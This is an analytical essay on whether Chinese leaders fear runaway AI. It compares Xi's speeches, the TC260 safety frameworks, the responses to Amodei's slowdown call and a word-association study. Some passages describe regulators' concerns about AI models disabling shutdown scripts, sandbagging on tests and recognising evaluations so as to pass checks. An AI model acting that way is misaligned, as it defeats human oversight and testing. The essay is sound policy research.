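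The foreign ministry answered on September 14, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said AI should benefit all of humanity and called for open and inclusive development, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry objected in particular to the chip restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month, which gave the ministry good reason not to concede anything beforehand.

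State media were blunter. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). The same day, the paper's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless".

Four days later, Global Times published the results of what it called an investigation in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The article pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still buying computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to protect their market dominance.

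The *Global Times* doesn't speak for the leadership, but even its attacks don't dismiss the danger. In its editorial, it argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would make loss of control more likely. In the later article, it accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss, but rejected Amodei's motives and his remedy.

Other state media treated slowing down as an open question. On October 1, the *People's Daily* website carried a *Science and Technology Daily* article whose headline asked whether AI development needed to slow down now that loss-of-control incidents were happening so often.

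China's refusal to slow down on Amodei's terms is weak evidence about whether its leaders fear runaway AI. He asked China to accept a slower race in which it would stay behind. A government could be very frightened of runaway AI and still refuse, especially if it thought the Americans would cheat. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing wouldn't put at risk after years of catching up, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

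Chinese officials instead backed a framework led by the United Nations, saying that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). That would give China and its friends a say in the rules, which Amodei's plan might not. But UN negotiations usually take years, and a government that expected to lose control of AI soon would probably want something quicker as well, so China's leaders seem to think they have time.

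The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering on the same day that TC260, the CAC's standards committee, warned of AI that improves itself beyond human control. TC260 must have written most of its document before Amodei's essay appeared, so it can't have been copying him. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. They agree on much of the danger but disagree about slowing down and about who should be ahead when that danger arrives.

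### Is it only a formula?

A sceptic can accept that Xi said all this and still doubt that he is worried. The phrase "always under human control" wasn't new when he used it in Shanghai, since his Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023. The word "control" can also still be read politically.

"Loss of control" is newer in Xi's speeches on AI, but officials also use it for small-scale problems. In version 3.0, TC260 applies the term (*shikong*) to a single robot that malfunctions in a warehouse or on a production line and sets off a chain of accidents. Such accidents can be serious for people nearby, but they don't involve AI seeking power.

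The sceptic can also point to Xi's audience. Xi was addressing foreign leaders and celebrating the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that China had set up in Shanghai. A country that wants to lead global AI governance needs to sound responsible. Xi's concrete promises fit this explanation, since none was specifically designed to keep AI under control.

This argument is much weaker because Xi has also raised the subject with Chinese audiences. His January warning to the Politburo and his "double-edged sword" remark to Chinese scientists were less specific than the Shanghai speech, but they make it hard to believe that he made up the concern for foreigners.

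Xi also uses one of the five sentences in his point on risk to complain about overstretching national security. The regulators do something similar in Version 3.0, which lists export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, a few pages after the passage on models that resist being shut down. Xi can sincerely fear both runaway AI and American sanctions. But his complaint shows which safety measures he is likely to reject. An agreement to limit dangerous models would require someone to decide which models are too dangerous, and if Washington decided, Xi could call it another case of overstretching.

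Support for open source is harder to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. Users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms as well as its political filters, and TC260 notes that the developer can't fix every copy. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source just before his point on human control. He may believe that today's open models aren't dangerous enough to matter, or that the commercial and diplomatic benefits are worth the risk. Either way, he isn't treating loss of control as an emergency.

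Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In this view, control allows AI to advance quickly. Many of the American researchers who warn about AI think nobody yet knows how to control it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) makes the same contrast, reporting that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Ma, the Fudan researcher, seems to be in between. He finds talk of an AI doomsday exaggerated but thinks safety has to keep pace with capability.

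### What the details add

The frameworks are too specific to be a slogan, which is the best reply to the sceptic. They describe how a model might disable its shutdown script or deliberately perform badly in a test. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners could have kept repeating "human control" without this detail. A regulator concerned mainly with forbidden content would have no reason to include it, or to write about whether people can interrupt an AI system, because neither helps the Party control public opinion.

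Regulators have also begun to issue instructions that address this concern. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions, Reuters reports. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators shifted their focus this year from what AI says to what it does.

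A sceptic can fairly reply that specific language from TC260 proves only that TC260 is worried. The CAC also has its own reasons to keep publishing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the regulator keep its influence over AI policy. Identifying a new danger every September is therefore useful to the CAC, even if the danger is real.

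State media gave the danger little publicity in China. CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) covered risk grading, testing and the duties of companies, and presented the framework as giving equal weight to development and security. It didn't mention self-improving AI or loss of control. The editors may have found these subjects too speculative for a news report, or not wanted to frighten people whom the state is encouraging to use AI.

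Before 2024 there was no official Chinese account of what losing control of AI would involve, so a leader who used the phrase could have meant almost anything. By July 2026 there were two versions of an official account, and Xi used the same phrase and the same categories of risk. He more likely than not meant, at least in part, what the regulators meant. Loss of control has become a concern of the top leadership in a modest sense. Xi accepts it as a danger the state should prepare for, but he has given no sign that he would slow AI down because of it.

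The preparations are still thin. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could pass all three, a weakness that TC260 itself describes. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Su thinks China's centralised authority could help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States, but Leia Wang doubts that either government is ready for one.

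## How the risks rank when the texts are compared

Any one of the leaders' texts on AI, read alone, could suggest a ranking of AI's dangers. Chen Yixin's article begins with propaganda, the October 2026 employment guidelines are almost entirely about jobs, and Xi's Shanghai speech returns twice to keeping AI under control. Comparing the texts shows whether any of these rankings holds across them.

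### Ten texts side by side

The table covers six texts that Xi wrote, delivered or announced, two from the Party's Central Committee, one from a minister and one from the State Council's General Office. The numbers show the order in which the dangers first appear in each text. A question mark means a general word such as "security" or "controllable" might cover the danger, and a dash means the text doesn't mention it.

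| Text | Issuer or speaker | Audience | Jobs | Order | Ethics | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the World AI Conference, September 2018 | Xi | Foreign and Chinese delegates | 1 | ? | 2 | – |
| Politburo session on AI, October 2018 | Xi | Party | – | ? | 1 | ? |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi, for the government | Foreign governments | – | 1 | 3 | 2 |
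| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | Party and state | – | ? | – | ? |
| Employment opinions, September 2024 | Central Committee and State Council | Officials | 1 | – | – | – |
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Xi | Party | – | ? | 1 | ? |
| World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Xi | Foreign leaders | – | ? | 1 | 2 |
| Article on AI's dangers, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, a minister | Officials and specialists | – | 1 | 2 | – |
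| Employment guidelines, October 2026 | State Council General Office | Officials | 1 | ? | ? | – |
| APEC CEO Summit speech, November 2026 | Xi | Business leaders | – | – | – | – |

Only dangers that come from AI count, so Xi's wish in 2018 to use AI in public security does not count as a concern about order. "Order" covers propaganda, manipulated public opinion, unrest and threats to the political system. "Ethics" covers any use of the word itself, as well as bias and invasions of privacy. Loss of control counts only where the author asks for AI to stay under human control or warns that it might not. The codes for Chen cover his six risks, and those for documents on wider subjects cover the passages on AI.

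Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 shows how the coding works. In Xinhua's Chinese text, he begins with earlier inventions that changed how people produce and live. He doesn't mention lost jobs there, and the Chinese word for employment appears nowhere in the speech, so jobs get a dash. He then asks four questions. The one about how people should get along with thinking machines is too general to count as a fear of losing control. He also asks about *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, so order gets a question mark. Next he asks how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, so ethics gets a 1. Human control first appears in his later advice on risk and gets a 2.

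Another coder could defend ranking the risks by emphasis, which would put control first. Xi mentions ethics only in that question and in a list of rules that China is improving, while he makes human control part of his advice and warns about loss of control again near the end. Two people can agree more easily on order of appearance, but it is a weaker guide to what Xi cares about.

Jobs and ethics each come first among the dangers in three of the ten texts, social order in two and loss of control in none. The leaders name no danger in the other two. These counts overstate how much the leaders rank the dangers, because four of the texts mention only one.

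Two texts mention both ethics and loss of control; one lists ethics first and the other lists loss of control first. Both of the texts that mention order and ethics list order first, which slightly supports the view that political order comes first. But one of those texts is by the minister of state security, and the other is the 2023 Initiative, whose passage on public opinion concerns interference by foreign states.

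The ranking depends more on how the question marks are read than on the numbers. Only two texts mention order by name, but the count rises to eight if we include every general word that might cover it. Counted the same way, loss of control rises from two texts to five. A fear of disorder appears nearly everywhere if the reader takes *anquan* to usually mean Party rule, but almost nowhere if the reader takes it to mean product safety.

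The Third Plenum's decision is especially vague. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes two clauses from it, in which the Central Committee calls for better "mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" and for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe. Officials could carry out both by censoring chatbots, testing models for dangerous behaviour, or doing some of each.

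### Does the audience explain the pattern?

The ten texts only partly support the idea that leaders talk to Chinese officials about jobs and to foreigners about human control. Such a split would make sense, because officials have to deal with unemployment, whereas a promise to keep AI under control makes a government sound responsible abroad and commits it to little.

| Danger that appears by name | Foreign or mixed audience (4 texts) | Chinese audience (6 texts) |
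|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 | 2 |
| Order | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 0 |

A document's subject predicts whether it mentions AI's effect on jobs better than its audience does. The two domestic texts that mention it are both about employment. The other four, which include both Politburo sessions on AI, don't mention it. The earliest mention, however, was in a letter to an international conference.

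The part about human control looks stronger, since the table shows loss of control named only in texts for foreigners. But the table leaves out Xi's January 2026 warning to the Politburo about technology getting out of control, because he was discussing future industries in general. If it were added, one of the seven domestic texts would mention loss of control.

Timing could also explain the difference. The table's last Politburo session on AI came before regulators made preventing loss of control a principle of their framework, and the Shanghai speech came after. Xi might have used the same language with the Politburo by July 2026, but the table has no later Party text on AI to test this.

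The clearest counterexample is Xi's speech to business leaders in Shenzhen on November 18, 2026, at a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. His audience was largely foreign, as in Shanghai, but he mentioned none of AI's dangers. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he lists large AI models among the region's achievements and presents cooperation on AI as a way to "provide strong impetus for economic growth".

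Xi made light of machines doing people's work. In the Chinese text from Xinhua, robots "enter the workplace to *dagong*" and robot dogs "go down to the countryside to farm". *Dagong* means working for wages, and Chinese people often use it when talking about migrant workers. Xi then mentioned self-driving vehicles and drones that deliver takeaway meals. The official English version has only "factory and farm robots" and "drone delivery", which leaves out the joke about wage labour.

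Less than a month after the State Council published its request for caution about the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, Xi told investors that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for machines that could replace drivers and delivery riders. The two messages don't strictly contradict, because a government can test driverless cars and still plan for the drivers who lose their work. But an official in Shenzhen who had read both would have reason to think the caution had limits.

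A leader who wants foreign companies to invest has good reason to leave out the dangers, so the speech is poor evidence that Xi has stopped worrying about them. It does show that he doesn't raise human control with every foreign audience.

The occasion seems to matter more than the listeners' rank. On November 19, Xi addressed the leaders of the APEC economies, who were closer in rank to his Shanghai audience than the executives were. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (Xi, 2026), he calls AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and encourages the "broad application of AI" without naming a danger in that passage. He mentions employment separately, alongside vocational skills and healthy ageing, and doesn't connect it to AI.

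The previous year's APEC meeting, in Gyeongju, South Korea, is an intermediate case. According to Xinhua's text, Xi wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, but his passage on AI didn't mention jobs or human control. He was also promoting China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which gave him a reason to talk about governance. If the table included the AI passages from these two meetings, loss of control would appear in two of six foreign texts.

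This test gives little support to the view that political order comes first, because neither Politburo readout presents ideology or public opinion as something AI threatens. Supporters of that view can reply that the Party's hold on power is too basic to need repeating at a meeting about technology. That may be true, but then their evidence has to come from the rules rather than the speeches.

The claim that loss of control has become a top concern has slightly more support, because Xi himself has used the phrase. But none of the collective Party texts in the table contains it.

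The Shenzhen speech fits the growth-first view best, though it was an investment pitch and would have been mostly about growth whatever Xi feared. It fits worst with the official position that development and security always go together, because Xi praised AI's contribution to growth and said nothing about making AI secure. His remark that there is "no prosperity without security" was about peace in the region.

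### What word association can measure

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses computer analysis to examine whether the European Union, the United States and China mean the same thing when they write about AI safety. It covers official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive documents such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and strategic texts such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

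They first joined fixed expressions, so that "high risk" counted as one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they split the Chinese texts into words with a standard program and their own dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. They then moved a 15-word window through the texts and counted how often each pair of words appeared in it together.

Common words often share a window by accident. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. They first compare how often two words, x and y, occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

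PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. They then divide the result so that scores for rare and common pairs fall on one scale:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / [−log₂ P(x, y)]

Scores range from −1 (the words never occur together) to 1 (they always do), and 0 means that they occur together as often as chance would predict.

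In the Chinese texts, *anquan* appears in 2,294 windows, "stability" (*wending*) in 135, and both words in 128. Guo and Zhang don't state the total number of windows, but their scores imply about 6,200. The calculation for this pair then runs as follows:

1. *Anquan* is in 2,294 / 6,200, or 37%, of the windows, and "stability" is in 135 / 6,200, or 2.2%.
2. By chance, both would appear in about 0.8% of the windows, or 50 of them.
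3. They actually appear together in 128, which is about 2.56 times as many. The PMI is log₂ 2.56, or 1.36.
4. The pair's share of all windows is 128 / 6,200, or 0.0206, and −log₂ 0.0206 is 5.60.
5. The NPMI is 1.36 / 5.60, or about 0.24.

"Stability" had the strongest association with *anquan* (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). In the European texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "health" (0.517), and in the American ones with "robustness" (0.383), a system's ability to keep working under difficult conditions. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that *anquan* in China is in practice a synonym for maintaining social order.

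This conclusion is based on very few mentions. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that appears once will normally fall into 15 windows, so the 135 windows containing "stability" represent only about nine mentions. The American result is even weaker, because "robustness" falls into just 15 windows, as many as a single mention would produce.

The ranking also partly reflects how common the words are. "Stability" scores higher than "rights and interests" because it appears more often, but a larger share of the windows that contain "rights and interests" also contain *anquan* (100%, compared with 95% for "stability").

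The word "stability" doesn't always mean social stability. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to provide a "safe, stable and continuous" service, meaning that the service must run reliably. A program that counts neighbouring words can't distinguish this use from a warning about protests.

A larger corpus would make the scores more reliable, but they still wouldn't measure fear. The sentences "AI threatens social stability" and "AI strengthens social stability" have opposite meanings but would affect the score in the same way. Many of the phrases are official formulas that would appear whether or not any leader was worried.

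Raw word counts are no better as a guide to how the risks rank. *Anquan* appears 196 times in the Chinese corpus and "development" 59 times, probably because governments write regulations mainly to prevent things from going wrong.

Guo and Zhang's results fit the view that order comes first, but they add little about priorities for anyone who already accepted that *anquan* is broader than "safety". Their detailed list of about fifty Chinese terms includes "ethics" but no word for employment or loss of control, so it can't show how the four concerns compare. Guo and Zhang don't claim to measure fear, and they warn that policy texts describe an official ideal, which officials may not enforce.

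### Risks in American and Chinese documents

Reading documents for meaning can avoid some of these problems. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about AI's risks or ways of governing it. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so their work helps test the idea that Chinese concern about control is meant only for foreigners.

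The researchers judged how far the two countries agreed on each of eight categories of risk. They found strong agreement about unreliable systems and systems that don't give users enough information. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, systems whose workings nobody can explain, and systems that fail in unusual conditions. It was weak only on privacy.

The researchers classed loss of control under dangerous capabilities. They found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of these dangers in the American ones. This concern appeared in Chinese domestic texts before regulators published their first safety framework in September 2024, so it can't have been meant only for foreign audiences.

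However, the leaders may not have shared this concern. Only three of the 30 Chinese documents came from Party bodies, while companies wrote 13 and supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages. Companies have their own reasons to write about advanced risks, including a wish to look as sophisticated as their American competitors.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in an updated safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A state-linked institute tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but it classed this weapons risk as "content security", a kind of forbidden text alongside gambling and pornography.

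This suggests that Chinese institutions adapted their existing system of content control to new dangers. It gives some support to the order-first view, but habit could explain it just as well as fear of disorder. An institute that already has staff and software for checking what chatbots say will naturally start with those checks.

None of the study's eight categories covers jobs or political order, so the study can't be used to rank either against loss of control. The researchers adapted most of the categories from a framework developed at Georgetown University. If they had started from the list of risks that China's internet regulator gave in September 2026, they would have had a category for falling demand for labour. They also settled disagreements between coders by discussion and didn't calculate how often coders agreed.

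### Rules, guidelines and voluntary frameworks

Rules are better evidence of priorities than speeches are, and the four concerns have received very different kinds.

| Concern | Strongest measures so far | Who has to comply | Consequence of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political order | Binding content rules and an assessment before launch | Companies offering AI to the public | They can't legally launch or keep running the service |
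| Ethics | Binding rules on companion chatbots | Companies offering those services | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |
| Jobs | Employment guidelines, plus existing labour law | Officials; employers only under labour law | Trouble with superiors; compensation for wrongly dismissed workers |
| Loss of control | Voluntary safety frameworks and guidance on agents | Nobody, strictly speaking | Possibly a more difficult inspection |

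Political order ranks first and loss of control last when the texts are compared by legal force. This is the clearest ranking from any of these comparisons, and it is good evidence for the view that order comes first.

The risks rank differently by the seniority of who addressed them. Regulators and ministries issued the content rules, but the Central Committee told officials to respond to AI's effect on jobs, and Xi called for prompt measures against loss of control. The Party's most senior leaders have therefore spoken most directly about the two risks with the weakest rules. They may be slow to turn their words into law, or they may want officials to pay attention to these risks without burdening companies much.

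The triggers for government checks are also evidence of how each country ranks the risks. Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, used computing power as a rough sign of what a model could do. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological data. China's registration system depends on whether a service could sway or mobilise the public. Chinese officials could have drawn on other proposals, since Siddiqui and colleagues report that Chinese scholars and industry experts have proposed oversight based on capability or computing power.

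Leaders may regulate a danger weakly even if they care about it a lot. Political content is fairly easy to test for, but leaders who were seriously worried about losing control of AI might begin with a voluntary framework because they wouldn't know what to make compulsory.

That excuse is much less convincing for jobs. Officials know how to enforce labour law, so the State Council could have made the buffer period for displaced workers compulsory. The most likely reason it didn't is that doing so would have made AI more expensive to adopt. The weak employment guidelines are therefore better evidence for the growth-first view than the weak safety frameworks are.

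Even the binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, so the government could be strict about political content and still put growth first where AI raises productivity most.

The Chinese state has been much stricter about political content than about jobs or loss of control, so it hasn't given every kind of security equal weight.

### Runaway AI and disorder in daily life

Different dangers may also need different tools, as the financial news outlet Yicai argued in an editorial on September 23, 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. The editorial, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (roughly "Defining AI safety scientifically, protecting the healthy development of the AI ecosystem"), separates two kinds of insecurity.

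One fear is that AI will escape control. The editorial writer thought this fear was strongest among leading AI companies, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models the day before, despite their calls to slow down. The writer compared the fear to early anxiety about steam engines and cars, and concluded that society shouldn't slow AI down.

The other is the fear of disorder as AI enters daily life. People are letting personal agents make more decisions for them, but the law doesn't clearly settle who is responsible when an agent causes a dispute, or who may use, sell or profit from the data people hand over. Yicai said the law should define rights and responsibilities so that people could trust the technology.

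The "order" in this editorial consists of clear property rights, reliable contracts and somebody to hold responsible. It has little to do with Party rule, and the editorial doesn't mention propaganda, unrest or unemployment. So a Chinese author can worry about economic and social order in a sense that a Western business lawyer would recognise. Analysts who count every reference to order as a sign of political fear will exaggerate that fear.

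Yicai doesn't speak for the leadership, and its editorial departs from Xi's position. Xi had called in July for prompt measures to guard against loss of control, but the editorial includes none. Its publication suggests that the authorities were not requiring every outlet to treat runaway AI as urgent, which is mild evidence against the view that runaway AI has become one of the leaders' main fears.
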